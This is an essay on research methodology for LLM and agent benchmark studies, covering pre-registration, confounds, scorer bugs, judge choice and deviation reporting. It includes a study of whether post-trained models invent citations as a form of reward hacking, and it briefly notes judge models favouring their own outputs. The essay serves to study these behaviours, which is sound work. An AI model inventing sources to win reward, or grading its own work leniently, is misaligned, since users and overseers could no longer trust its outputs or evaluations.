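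Many agent tasks also need a conversation partner, and researchers usually have another model play that part. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 played the customer in every run, so the customer did not cause differences between conditions. But Haiku was also one of the three agents under test, and a customer played by the same model may have been easier for it to handle. Models used as judges may similarly favor their own work. The *LLM Preamble* project had ten models grade code written by those same ten, and dropped every grade a model gave its own code.

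### The fake-citation study

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) fixed both a length control and how to interpret it before the main runs. The models in the study answer single questions and do not act as agents, but length can also confound an agent experiment.

Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. If the people or programs rating those answers give higher scores for citing sources but don't check them, post-training could encourage a model to invent sources.

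Naboulsi assembled 900 questions, 100 for each combination of three fields (US federal case law, science, and medicine) and three types. One type asks about well-known works, another asks about real but rarely cited works, and the third has no correct citation. Naboulsi froze the set on May 22, 2026, before querying any model, and put its hash in the pre-registration. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.

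Three days after the freeze, Naboulsi replaced 45 of the legal questions because they concerned court opinions from 2023 or later. The models' training data might not have included those cases, so a model could have answered wrongly only because a case was too recent. No model had answered any questions yet, and Naboulsi kept the original file with its own hash.

Twelve checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model at different stages of training, then answered the questions. They came from three series: two sizes of Tülu 3, which is built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and one size of OLMo 2. Each series had a base version and three post-trained ones. Every checkpoint answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers:

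- the question alone
- the question with a request for at least two academic citations
- the question with a statement that admitting uncertainty is better than giving a wrong citation
- the question with a request for at least three substantial paragraphs, and no mention of sources

The last prompt is the length-matched control. A model asked for sources might invent more of them just because its answer is longer.

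When post-trained checkpoints saw only the question, about 34 percent of their answers contained an invented citation. The request for citations raised this to 74 percent. Base checkpoints went from 9 percent to under 1 percent, largely because they stopped citing anything. (The study's other main prediction, about which questions would show the steepest rise with post-training, found no support.)

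Asking only for a long answer raised the rate from 34 to 45 percent. Asking for citations was followed by a 40-point rise, 28.4 points more than asking for length. Without the length control, a reader might credit all 40 points to the request for citations.

Those figures come from a corrected scoring pipeline. With the registered pipeline, the difference is only 12.6 points. In both, a program looked up each citation in databases, and a language model with web search judged those the program couldn't confirm. The registered pipeline accepted every citation the program confirmed. Naboulsi then checked 20 of these by hand and found that 8 were fabricated. Before fitting the main statistical model, Naboulsi had the language model re-examine 6,852 of the confirmed citations, and later reported both sets of results.

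The mistake affected the conditions unequally. A missed fabrication could change the verdict on 26 percent of answers to the citation prompt but only 15 percent of answers to the length prompt, so the registered pipeline understated the difference between them. Both pipelines support the conclusion that asking for citations has a larger effect than asking for length. The size of the difference is uncertain, because correcting one scoring step more than doubled the estimate and because Naboulsi did all the hand-checking alone.

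The judge also changed during the work. It labeled 37 percent of the first 16,500 citations fabricated and 49 percent of the next 7,500, although both batches had almost the same mix of questions, models and prompts. If Naboulsi had sent it one prompt condition at a time, this shift could have looked like an effect of the prompt. A test specified in advance showed no clear sign that the shift differed between prompts (p = 0.12). A related test, based on how much the judge searched, was significant, but only because of the uncertainty prompt, which is not part of the length comparison.

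### Amendment 10

The original plan covered how Naboulsi would interpret the length comparison if the citation prompt produced clearly more invented citations than the length prompt, or about as many, but not if it produced fewer. In a pilot with one of Anthropic's Haiku models, the citation prompt then did produce fewer, so that outcome now seemed the most likely.

Naboulsi drafted an amendment to fill the gap, but it failed two rounds of critical review. Every outcome in the draft was compatible with the thesis, so the comparison could no longer test it. Naboulsi locked a revised version on June 15, 2026, before the main experiment had produced any numbers for this comparison.

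| Citation prompt minus length prompt | Reading in the first draft | Reading in the locked version |
|---|---|---|
| +5 points or more | Supports an effect specific to citations | The same |
| Between −5 and +5 | Leaves the thesis open until there are more data | Thesis not supported |
| −5 points or less | Evidence of a broader kind of reward hacking | A loss: length is not ruled out and may be the main cause |

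The amendment also had to specify how to calculate the difference. In the pilot data, the simple gap between the two rates was −7 points, while the average difference from the statistical model was −2 points. Only the first would have counted as a loss, so a researcher free to choose between them could have avoided the loss. Naboulsi committed to the model-based average, for post-trained checkpoints only.

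The main experiment's result fell in the top row with either pipeline, and the lower ends of the confidence intervals were 25.6 and 10.8 points. The losing outcome was possible but did not occur, so the positive result is better evidence than it would have been under the first draft.

Chen also registered in advance how to interpret a result. In the retail tasks, one agent stalled in 6.5 percent of runs when the simulated customer wrote in English and 13.2 percent when the customer wrote in Chinese. Chen planned to repeat the comparison with airline tasks and set down two possible readings, one of which was that the effect did not generalize. In the airline runs, the agent stalled in 9.7 percent of runs with English and 4.3 percent with Chinese, so Chen applied that reading and limited the earlier finding to the retail set-up.

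### A scorer that passed failed runs

Chen's main finding is a flaw in the scoring. In τ-bench, the benchmark Chen used, agents handle customers' requests by changing records in a database. The scoring function works out the correct final state by resetting the database and carrying out a reference solution. It returns the right verdict but leaves the database in that reference state. This does no harm if the harness uses the verdict immediately, but Chen's harness scored each run again after the session ended, so it compared the reference state with itself. An agent that only said goodbye would therefore pass the database check.

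Chen couldn't regenerate the 4,320 runs, but could replay each agent's recorded actions on a clean database. The replay matched all 33,402 recorded tool outputs exactly. Runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883, and the overall success rate fell from 94.3 to 65.5 percent.

If the error had added the same amount to every agent's score, comparisons between agents would have survived. Because it turned failures into passes, agents with more failures of this kind gained more from it:

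| Agent | Original success rate | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from a statistical tie for first place to 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus. Each agent had 1,080 runs. More runs would not have helped, because the same scorer would have graded them all.

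Chen recommends two easy checks: scoring a finished run twice and confirming that scoring leaves the database unchanged. Before the first run, the note-taking researcher could similarly confirm that the hidden tests fail on the broken program and pass on a known repair.

### Rivals nobody named

Chen's plan for those 4,320 runs varied the customer's language and held the task, agent, simulator model and repetition fixed. These controls did not protect against the scoring error, because nobody had suspected a problem with the scorer.

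Shuffling the order of the runs gives some protection against confounds that nobody thought of, because a slow server or an unannounced update is then as likely to affect one condition as the other. But shuffling can't remove a confound that comes with the treatment itself. The paragraph about keeping notes also includes an instruction to reread the work before each edit. If rereading alone is what helps, every run in the notes condition will benefit from it, and the formatting paragraph can't rule this out because it controls only for length.

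The fake-citation study has a similar gap. The length-matched prompt rules out long answers as the full explanation, but Naboulsi points out that the model may simply be following instructions. A post-trained model asked for two citations, with no way to look anything up, may invent them even if its training never rewarded fake sources. Naboulsi concludes that separating this from reward hacking would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

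## Reporting, analysis and design changes told apart

A researcher who has fixed the metric and the confound controls may still have to change something once the runs begin. They can truthfully tell readers that the design is intact even if the change has ruined the test, because the test depends on more than the design.

### What each kind of change alters

A plan has three layers, so it can change in three ways. Let d stand for the design, y for the data and f for the analysis, so that the verdict is f(y). The design determines which data can arise and how likely they are, but not what y will be.

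A design change replaces d, so different data could have arisen. Raising the step limit in the note-taking study from 200 to 400 is a design change even if every run finishes within 150 steps, because a run could have gone past 200.

An analysis change replaces the analysis f and leaves the data y unchanged. For example, the researcher might count an unsubmitted repair as a success or replace Fisher's test with another test.

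A reporting change, such as a new title, alters neither the data that could have arisen nor the verdict.

A bug fix can change the design, the analysis or the reporting, depending on where the bug is. Fixing the tool that shows the agent its files changes the design, because it changes what the agent does. Fixing the scoring script changes the analysis, and fixing the code that draws the graphs changes only the reporting.

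### Three questions to ask of any change

1. **Would the raw logs differ?** The logs record everything the agent saw and did. Two runs under identical settings differ anyway, so the question is whether the change could have affected what the runs contain.
2. **Would the estimand differ?** The estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, as distinct from the method of estimating it. In the note-taking study, it is how much the notes paragraph raises the probability of passing all hidden tests within 200 steps, for one model and one fault.
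3. **Could the choice have depended on results?** It could if the researcher had seen any outcomes, even partial ones, before making it.

The first two questions are independent of each other, so a change can fall into any of four groups:

| | Same estimand | Different estimand |
|---|---|---|
| **Same logs** | Another statistical test for the same difference | Number of steps in place of tests passed |
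| **Different logs** | Eight runs per condition in place of five | A 400-step limit, or a newer model |

Part of this comes from published guidance for psychologists. Under that guidance, researchers should list each deviation with its type, reason, timing and likely effect on how readers interpret the findings. According to the guidance, changes that depend on the data carry more risk of bias. The ten types of deviation describe what changed, such as study design, sample size, exclusion criteria or analytic approach, but one type can cover both design and analysis. For example, an exclusion rule may decide who takes part or whose answers count. The estimand is a standard idea in statistics. The question about logs and the order of the three questions are a working proposal, not part of the guidance.

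The logs come first because, if they are unaffected, the researcher can still run the registered analysis and publish it beside the new one. If they are affected, the data the plan called for may not exist.

An intact design means only that the data were collected as planned. If the researcher switches the metric from hidden tests to step counts after the tenth run, the logs stay the same, but the new metric measures something else, and the researcher may have chosen it because it gave a better result. A design can also change without affecting the test's error rate. If the provider withdraws the model before the first run and the researcher substitutes a newer version, the logs and the estimand both change, so the conclusion concerns a different model, but there were no results to influence the choice.

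### Five edits to frozen scripts

In the fake-citation study, Naboulsi edited the two main analysis scripts five times after freezing them. Three edits concerned a bootstrap, a method that refits a statistical model to thousands of simulated data sets to see how much the estimate varies. They spread the work over several processors, let it resume after an interruption, and split it into chunks. The fourth edit stopped the program from rounding very small p-values toward zero when it saved them. The fifth added two calculations that run only if the user asks for them.

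None of the edits changed the formula, the coding of outcomes or the list of hypotheses, so the logs and the estimand stayed the same. Naboulsi could have seen results before making some of the edits, but had little to gain from them because they did not change any estimate.

A departure from the plan outside the scripts mattered more than the five edits to the frozen code. The plan specified confidence intervals from 10,000 bootstrap samples, but Naboulsi found that these would take about 19,200 hours of processor time. The paper therefore gives Wald intervals, which are calculated directly from each estimate's standard error. This changes the analysis but not the estimand. It can hardly affect the main finding about citation prompts, where the evidence is overwhelming, though it might slightly move the interval limits for the weaker results.

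### A different unit of analysis

For the abliteration study, Fafuła had each model make five predictions for each of 60 stocks in each of 18 weeks. The plan was to reduce each set of five to a consensus, giving 1,080 units per model. The published analysis instead uses all 5,400 predictions per model and calculates uncertainty by resampling whole weeks.

Resampling weeks leaves the logs unchanged and affects only the confidence intervals. It usually widens them, because it treats the data as 18 independent blocks and allows for stocks that move together. Fafuła calls this the more conservative choice, and a researcher trying to manufacture an effect would be unlikely to choose it.

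Less obviously, dropping the consensus step changes the estimand slightly. If a model predicts a rise 60 percent of the time, about 68 percent of sets of five predictions would have a majority for a rise. The share of optimistic predictions and the share of optimistic majorities are therefore different quantities.

The two figures can't differ much in this study, because between 91 and 95 percent of the sets were unanimous, depending on the model. Even if every remaining set split three to two in the same direction, a model's share would move by only about 3.6 percentage points. The optimism gaps were 12.2 and 7.4 points, so the change probably makes little difference to the optimism finding.

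### A system prompt added and a check left out

IatroBench includes 22 medical cases, each written once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. A scorer rates each reply from 0 to 4 by how much essential information it leaves out, and the gap is the score for the reply to the patient's version minus the score for the reply to the doctor's. Gringras lists the deviations from the plan in a table that compares what the registration specified with what happened.

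The plan specified no system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's message, but the models received "You are a helpful AI assistant." This is a design change because even a bland instruction can alter a reply, and the estimand becomes the gap under that instruction. Both versions of each case came with the same prompt, so the prompt isn't an obvious alternative explanation for the gap. The table gives no date for the change, so readers can't tell from it whether results could have influenced the change.

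The missing check is harder to classify. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the main scores, following a protocol written by a physician. Gringras had planned to compare these scores with physicians' scores and to revise the scoring prompt if kappa fell below 0.60, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two physicians did grade 100 replies, but Gringras compared their grades with those of a different judge, Gemini 3 Flash. Opus had scored only seven of those replies, and its scores for them averaged 1.43, while the two physicians' scores averaged 0.14 and 0.00.

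Skipping the check didn't change any model's reply, so the answer to the first question is no. But under the plan, the scoring procedure depended on the check. If agreement had been too low, Gringras would have revised the prompt, which might have changed the scores. Seven replies are too few to show that the check would have failed, though they suggest that Opus was much harsher than the doctors.

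Gringras also departed from the plan by analyzing pilot data, which the plan excluded. A pilot run supplied 540 of the 785 main scores. If the pilot helped shape the hypotheses, those scores can't test them independently.

One change to the analysis altered the result for the first hypothesis, which was that each model's typical omission score would exceed 0.5. The analysis as run supported this for all six models. The registered analysis, which averages the scores for each case and excludes empty replies, supported it for five models but not for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.08). Gringras reports both results, which is possible because the change did not alter the replies.

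### An estimand shift

Sometimes several changes together replace the research question. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Exploratory As-Analyzed No-Detection of Culturally-Marked Predicate-Triggered PII Amplification*, tested a system that looks up documents and has a language model answer from them. The documents contained names, addresses and other personal details of invented people. They hypothesized that the system would leak more of these details when a query described the person with a cultural stereotype than when it used a neutral cultural description of similar length. The study covered four cultures, with 100 comparisons for each.

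| Item | Registered | What they ran |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the query | A request for a summary | A direct question about the detail |
| Guardrail | Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta | A filter that matches text patterns |
| Headline metric | Leaks that get past the guardrail | Leaks before the guardrail acts |
| Stereotype phrases | About 150 per culture | 43 in total |

Li and colleagues registered an estimand that measured a privacy risk of the whole system, including its protection, but the one they published describes how the language model behaves before any protection applies. They call this an estimand shift, state that it is more than a practical adjustment, and report no confirmatory result.

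The new form of query and the smaller set of phrases are design changes. The new metric is an analysis change, because the records contain both what the model wrote and what got past the filter. The change of guardrail falls between the two. The guardrail acts on a finished reply, so a researcher could still run Llama Guard 3 on the saved replies. In an agent's harness, replacing the guardrail would clearly be a design change, because a blocked message alters what the agent sees next.

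The reason for changing the query also depends on the change of metric. Li and colleagues found that requests for a summary made the model leak the detail 96 to 100 percent of the time before the guardrail, which left almost no room for a difference. That is a good reason to change the query if the metric counts leaks before the guardrail. But the registered metric counted leaks after it. Llama Guard 3 might have blocked enough replies to leave plenty of room for a difference, but they never ran it to find out.

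They changed the metric again after seeing results. For Latin American Spanish names, stereotyped queries produced 10 percentage points fewer leaks than neutral ones, the opposite of the prediction. The p-value was 0.006, below their threshold of 0.0125 for testing four cultures. They then noticed that queries for a name already contained the name. The model repeated it in 17 of 20 replies to these queries, and the scorer counted each repetition as a leak. Without the name queries, the difference was 8.75 points and no longer significant (p = 0.039).

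Removing those queries was sensible, and the hypothesis had no support under either metric. But the removal changed the estimand, even though the logs stayed the same, and Li and colleagues chose it based on the results. The error rate specified in the plan doesn't apply to the new figure, so they label it exploratory.

### Re-scoring old transcripts with a new judge

Re-scoring saved transcripts leaves the agent's behavior unchanged. It is a simple analysis change when the scorer is a fixed program, such as the hidden tests in the note-taking study, but a language model used as a judge produces new data.

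Naboulsi had the judge relabel 500 citations using identical prompts. About one verdict in six changed, after weighting the sample to match the full set. The judge searches the web, so the state of its tools may have contributed as well as chance. Either way, scoring again can change the verdicts, so a researcher could repeat it until the totals looked right.

The agent's logs and the judge's records therefore need separate answers to the first question. Whether a new judge changes the estimand depends on how the plan defined the outcome. If the outcome is whether a cited work exists, changing judges doesn't change the estimand, because a better judge is only establishing the same fact more accurately. How seriously an omission harms a patient is partly a matter of opinion, and if the plan defines that outcome as one judge's score, changing judges changes the estimand.

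The gap in IatroBench varies a good deal with the judge. Gringras reports an average of 0.38 points from the main scoring by Opus and 0.22 from Gemini 3 Flash. Smaller samples scored by three other judging set-ups gave 0.30, 0.16 and 0.07, and chance could explain the last two. The judges scored different sets of replies, so the choice of judge may not account for all of the variation. The figures for individual models vary more. Opus has a gap of 0.65 when it scores its own replies and 0.06 when Gemini 3 Flash scores them, while Llama 4's gap is 0.38 with Opus as judge and 0.83 with Gemini 3 Flash. A researcher free to choose the judge afterward could present Opus as having the largest gap or almost none.

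Re-scoring only some of the transcripts can also bias the results in one direction. When Naboulsi had the judge re-examine citations that a program had confirmed, it looked only at answers that had so far counted as free of fabrication. The correction changed the verdict on 1,458 answers, all in the same direction, because it could not clear an answer. Naboulsi's hand-check suggests that about a fifth of the judge's "fabricated" labels are wrong, so some of those changes are probably mistakes. Checking only one kind of verdict was reasonable given what had gone wrong, but re-scoring every run in every condition is safer where cost allows.

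### Dropping a run or running it again

Suppose the one failed run with notes failed because several commands timed out. The researcher could leave it out, which is an analysis change, or repeat it, which is a design change because it creates a log the plan did not include.

Dropping the failed run leaves four successes in four runs against one in five, and the p-value falls from 0.10 to 0.04. Repeating the run lowers the p-value to 0.02 if the agent succeeds this time, but leaves it at 0.10 if the agent fails again. Only dropping the run guarantees a significant result, even though it is the option that keeps the design intact.

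Dropping or repeating a run is harmless if the rule for doing so doesn't depend on the outcome or anything the treatment could affect. The note-taking plan allows another run only if the harness crashes before the model's first action, when the notes paragraph can't yet have made a difference. Excluding later failures is riskier. An agent that keeps notes issues more commands and so has more chances to time out, and dropping those runs would hide timeouts caused by taking notes.

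Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to refusals. A stereotyped query might make the model more likely to refuse, so they count a refusal as a reply without a leak and keep it in the comparison. Leaving refusals out would change the estimand to the leak rate among queries the model answered.

In IatroBench's main scores, the sign of GPT-5.2's gap between doctors and patients depends on the rule for empty replies. The model returned 17 empty replies to doctors and one to patients. If those replies get the worst possible score, the gap is −0.52, which means doctors fared worse. If Gringras excludes them, as the plan required, the gap is +0.41. Excluding them isn't neutral, since it estimates what doctors receive when they receive anything, but the plan set this rule in advance.

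Repeating a whole condition is easier to defend than repeating selected runs. Fafuła found that a formatting file supplied with the abliterated Gemma model had garbled the instructions, so he discarded all of that model's predictions and collected new ones with the correct file. The fault was in the input, anyone with the file can verify it, and the repair restored the identical prompts that the plan required. Fafuła had already used results from the faulty run to decide whether to extend the study, so those results could in principle have affected the decision to look for faults, but not whether the prompt was garbled.

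Li and colleagues repeated one side of a comparison for a less clear-cut reason. Their neutral descriptions of Latin American people had produced leaks 80 percent of the time, more than any other kind of query. Those descriptions used only three phrases, so they wrote seven new ones and ran them on the same documents. The leak rate was 70 percent, the same as for the stereotyped queries. Because they repeated only the side that looked odd, the new comparison is poor evidence about stereotypes. It is better evidence that three phrases were too few, which is how they use it. They report both versions.

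### Stopping early

Ending a study early changes the design, since the remaining runs never happen, but it doesn't change the estimand. The researcher's reason for stopping is what matters.

In the note-taking study, three successes in three runs with notes and none in three without would give a p-value of 0.05, which meets the plan's threshold. If the researcher checks after every pair of runs and stops as soon as the result is significant, the false-positive rate rises from 1.1 to 2.1 percent, assuming notes have no effect and the agent succeeds half the time. The rate stays under 5 percent only because the test is very conservative with ten runs. Stopping early can also inflate the estimated effect, since a study that stops at three successes against none gives a difference of 100 percentage points.

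If the researcher instead stops after six runs because the provider has withdrawn the model, the decision does not depend on the results. The shorter study has a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent, well below the threshold, but its power to detect a rise from 20 to 80 percent drops from 38 to 26 percent.

A decision to stop can also depend on results without being a design change, provided the plan includes it. Fafuła registered a rule to begin with 20 large companies and add 40 smaller ones only if at least one main hypothesis showed an effect. The first group's results might overstate the effect, because the study continued only if they showed one, but the second group provides a fresh test. In the second group, abliteration raised optimism by 11.1 percentage points for Gemma and 8.2 for Qwen, compared with 14.3 and 5.7 in the first.

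Resuming data collection after a disappointing result raises a concern because it gives the prediction a second chance to succeed. Naboulsi had registered 23 model checkpoints but ran 12, which lowered the power of one main test from 97.5 to 73 percent. After that test showed no effect, Naboulsi added three checkpoints under a rule written before collecting their answers. Naboulsi kept the 12-checkpoint result as the registered one and reported the 15-checkpoint result beside it. The second test did not support the prediction either.

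### Promoting a secondary outcome

Outcome switching means changing a study's primary or secondary outcomes after the study has begun. A notorious example in medicine is Study 329, which tested the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers. Its protocol named two primary and six secondary outcomes, and the drug did no better than a placebo on any of them. After an initial look at the data, the investigators added nineteen new outcomes, four of which favored the drug. The drug company used the trial to market paroxetine for young people for years.

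The patients, doses and measurements would have been the same whichever outcomes the investigators emphasized, so a defender of the trial could truthfully have said that switching outcomes left the design intact.

Promoting an outcome to primary changes the analysis, even if the researcher would have calculated both results anyway, because the verdict depends on the primary metric. Suppose the note-taking researcher finds no significant difference in tests passed, finds one in the number of steps, and concludes that the data support the hypothesis. The researcher has changed the rule for reaching a verdict and chosen a new estimand based on the results.

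The effect of promoting a second outcome on the false-positive rate also depends on whether both outcomes must be significant or just one. Naboulsi had two ways of coding how far a model's training had progressed and, in an early draft, planned to report whichever gave a significant result. With two independent tests at 5 percent each, that raises the false-positive rate to 9.75 percent. The registered plan required both to be significant, which reduces power but can't raise the rate above 5 percent.

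An added analysis that a paper features prominently sometimes only summarizes registered results. Gringras planned a separate test of the gap for each of five models, and three were significant after correction for multiple tests. The abstract leads with an added test of the average gap across all five (p = 0.003). The average is a different estimand, and it doesn't show whether one model has a large gap and another has almost none. But it points in the same direction as the registered tests, and the table of deviations lists it as an addition.

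If the note-taking researcher states that the registered test found no effect but devotes the abstract to the number of steps, only the reporting has changed. A reader who stops at the abstract may still believe that notes worked.

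## When a change was made and how that is shown

To judge whether a change could have depended on results, readers need to know when it was made and which results existed at that time. They also need a reason to believe this information.

### What the researcher has already seen

Before the first run, the researcher can change anything, including the hypothesis, without affecting the test's error rate. They only have to rewrite the plan and date the new version.

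After a pilot, the researcher may have used its results to choose the notes paragraph or the step limit. This doesn't change the false-positive rate if the analysis excludes the pilot runs. If notes make no difference, ten new runs will give a significant result in about 1 percent of studies, however the researcher chose the wording.

Counting the pilot runs can raise the false-positive rate a lot. Suppose the researcher tries two runs in each condition, registers the plan only because both runs with notes succeeded and both runs without notes failed, and then includes those four runs among the ten. If notes do nothing and the agent succeeds half the time, the other six runs have 64 equally likely outcomes, and 7 of those outcomes make the final result significant, so the false-positive rate is 10.9 percent.

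One of the fourteen training runs in *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) was a pilot that had finished before Sakib froze the plan, and Sakib disclosed this in the plan. The study trains a small tool-using agent by having it attempt each task eight times and rewarding the better attempts. Simulated tools fail at random, so an attempt can do badly through bad luck. Sakib tested whether the agent learns faster when all eight attempts face the same failures.

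The main test under tool failures compared three pairs of runs. It required shared failures to raise the average success rate during training by at least 0.03, with a gain in every pair. The differences were 0.054, −0.002 and 0.059, and the pair with 0.054 included the pilot run. The average of all three was 0.037, above the 0.03 threshold, but without that pair it would have been 0.0285. The test failed with or without the pilot's pair because another pair showed a small loss.

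Once the researcher has seen some of the main results, a change can safely apply only to runs that don't exist yet. A researcher who has read six of the ten note-taking runs can't raise the step limit for the last four and pool all ten, because the first six may have prompted the change, but they can start a new set of runs with the higher limit. Sometimes the runs exist but nobody has opened them, as in the study of structural tools for small coding agents, and readers have to take the team's word that they were unopened.

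*Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis* (Yeh, 2026) is a study of engineering software that compares methods for estimating how likely a structure is to fail. Yeh sorts the thirteen amendments made after the freeze by timing, with eight before the main experiments and five after the first stage of results. One of the five added a test problem with 100 variables, which Yeh chose because of those results. Yeh then ran the registered tests unchanged on new data. Yeh treats the outcome as confirmatory because the prediction came before the data, but labels the problem a post-freeze addition wherever it appears. The label is useful because a researcher who picks problems in this way may find effects that are real but not typical.

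After seeing the result of a registered test, a researcher can still explore the data or register a new test on new runs. *Explore or Confirm?* repeated the only one of its six registered comparisons that had survived correction for multiple tests. In the original comparison, giving DeepSeek V3.1 an explicit rule for its final choice improved that choice by 0.07, on a scale where the best possible score is 8.76 (p = 0.0075). The repeat was registered before any of its model calls were made, and it used 120 new random seeds. The improvement shrank to 0.008, with a confidence interval from −0.036 to 0.052.

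### Five amendments on one day

The *LLM Preamble* project tests coding agents' standing instructions, or preambles. All five amendments to its pre-registration are dated May 22, 2026, after pilot work and before the main run. *Amendments to the pre-registration* gives the trigger, change and justification for each.

| | Trigger | Change | Stated justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | None of 11 items in the scoring rubric showed up in 30 pilot programs | A new 11-item rubric replaced the old 14-item one | Items that never vary can't show an effect |
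| A2 | No program in any condition had the flaw that one task was meant to provoke | Dropped the task, leaving seven | The plan had a clause for this case |
| A3 | An objection that agents in real use mostly run on reasoning models | Added three reasoning models to seven others | The result should apply to models people use |
| A4 | The same model identifier returned reasoning on one call and none on another | Requested high reasoning effort explicitly and logged the provider | Without this, the "reasoning" label depends on routing |
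| A5 | A single judge model scored seven of nine rubric items as faultless | Ten judges, and a prompt telling them that a faultless score should be uncommon | The judge was at fault, and the rubric was sound |

A2 and A4 didn't change the research question. A2 dropped a task in which the flaw was absent under every preamble, so the change couldn't favor any preamble and only narrowed the estimand from eight tasks to seven. A4 made the runs match their description. It records which provider answered each call but doesn't fix the provider, so a shift in routing could still add noise.

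A1 kept the main question and replaced some secondary ones. According to *Pre-registration*, the rubric can contribute at most a tenth of the headline score, and the rest comes from ratings of comments and of how idiomatic the code is. The tests on individual rubric items changed. The old rubric covered faults such as code that silently ignores errors, and the new one covers faults such as inconsistent error handling and missed edge cases. The project chose the new items because code of this kind varies on them. If it had chosen them because they responded to preambles in the pilot, a success in the main run would be weaker evidence about code quality in general.

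A5 is harder to defend. The new prompt told judges that realistic code usually has mild or moderate faults on at least three of the nine items. Scores from a panel of three judges then varied enough on all nine, and the project took this as evidence that the change worked. But because the prompt had told the judges to expect faults, the variation doesn't show that the scores are accurate. The judges used the same prompt for every preamble, so the change probably didn't favor one over another.

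A3, which widened the pool of models, is the hardest change to judge. The project argues that it preserved both questions because anyone can still look at the seven original models separately. The data do allow that, but the project justified the change by saying that the earlier pool "answered a question the user does not have", which amounts to saying that the main question needed replacing.

The criterion for success also changed. The plan accepts a significant result in any one of three groups. This rule can't be older than A3, because the group of reasoning models didn't exist before that amendment. A3 therefore added two chances of success and raised the false-positive rate. The result for all models together also fits the new question poorly, since seven of the ten models are of a kind the amendment called less relevant.

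A3 replaced the question, which was legitimate because no main run existed yet. It would have been cleaner to name the reasoning models as the primary group and treat the rest as secondary, but the extra chances at a significant result made no difference. *Worked Example*, another of the project's pages, reports a p-value of 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁸ for all models together, from 1,215 usable programs.

### Deciding in advance how to decide

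The clause behind A2 is a simple case of a staged plan, in which the researcher writes down before a pilot what they will do after each possible result. Vaccaro, who borrows the idea from Registered Reports, gives as one example adding 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy falls below 20 percent. The note-taking researcher could list several program faults in order and commit to moving to the next if the agent repairs the current one in all or none of six pilot runs. Notes can't raise a success rate that is already near 100 percent, and this rule would replace a fault that easy without leaving the researcher a choice to make after the pilot.

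Such rules can cover more than the design. Sakib's plan specified how to present the paper if the learning tests failed. The tests failed, and the paper became an analysis of when the method reduces noise, with the limits stated at the start.

A rule fixed in advance helps only if the researcher follows it. Cochran had planned to revise the grading instructions and regrade every answer if kappa, a measure of agreement between the human rater and the judge model, fell below 0.60. Kappa was 0.23, but Cochran kept the original grades, reported the failure and added sensitivity checks. Cochran's main stated reason is that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when most scores are near the top of the scale. This is a fair point, but it was also true when Cochran wrote the rule.

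### Showing that the plan came first

The simplest record is a file under version control. Git, the most common program for this, saves each version of a project as a commit, and the researcher can attach a name, called a tag, to the commit that holds the frozen plan. Git computes each commit's identifier from its contents and from the commit before it, so altering an old version changes every identifier from that point on. Readers who kept a copy from the time can detect such a change, but Git offers little protection to anyone else, because the dates come from the researcher's own computer and the owner of a repository can rewrite its history.

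The *LLM Preamble* project keeps its plan and its amendment log in a single file in the author's repository, as *Repo layout & reproduce* shows. The reasons for the changes are unusually easy to follow, but readers mostly have to take the author's word for the dates.

A published hash lets readers check that a file released later is the one the researcher had at the start, though the hash itself doesn't show when it was made. Cochran registered hashes of the questions and the 40 reference answers, which stay private because they contain internal material. The hashes commit Cochran to one answer key, but only someone who obtains the files can check that the key hasn't changed.

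To date a plan, the researcher sends the file's hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the time and signs both without seeing the file. Sakib had two authorities stamp the plan on September 8, 2026, so backdating it would have required both to cooperate or be compromised.

The stamps prove that the plan existed by that day, but not that it was accurate. The plan called for measurements at five saved points of the pilot run, but only two of them still existed, so Sakib had to amend it. It also described the final test tasks as never used for any decision, although Sakib had already seen results on them in three earlier checks.

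A timestamp also doesn't show how many other plans exist. A researcher could timestamp twenty versions of the note-taking plan, carry out all of them and report only one that succeeded. If each study has a 1.1 percent false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive is about 19 percent.

Readers need evidence that the plan existed by a certain time and that the data came later. Yeh committed the plan at 13:41 UTC on October 11, 2026, and the computing cluster recorded the start of the first main run at 22:31 the next day, about 33 hours later. For an agent study, a model provider's billing records could show when the runs started. Yeh declines to call the plan a pre-registration because it was an internal record and was not held in a public registry.

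A public registry dates the full text, keeps it unchanged and lets outsiders find it, but registration doesn't show that the researcher uploaded the right file. Cochran locked the plan at a git tag on July 3, 2026, and then registered an outdated draft with OSF by mistake. The registry doesn't accept replacements, so the draft is still there. The draft has the same hypotheses and main-test margin as the locked plan, but it specifies three repeats of each combination (1,440 runs) instead of two (960). It also lacks the locked plan's section on the pilot, which explains the reduction.

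Cochran points out that fewer runs make the main test harder to pass, because it requires a narrow confidence interval, so the smaller number didn't by itself make success easier. But someone could still have looked at the results after two repeats and stopped. The locked plan rules this out, but readers have only the author's tag as evidence of that plan. The runs began on the same day as the registration, so the dates alone can't show which came first.

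Some indirect evidence suggests that Cochran's plan predates its results. The plan predicted that the reorganized notes would save money only when the harness loaded the whole catalog into the prompt, but they cut costs by 30 to 58 percent in all three conditions. Someone who had already seen those results would be unlikely to write that prediction.

None of these records shows what the researcher knew when making a later change, so the researcher has to state it in an amendment log. In the entry for the changed measurements, Sakib states that the change came after the pilot run's results and before the remaining training runs. Readers can then judge the change, as far as they trust the entry. Sakib also admits that some later changes were not logged at the time and doesn't claim that the log is complete.

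### Unlimited piloting

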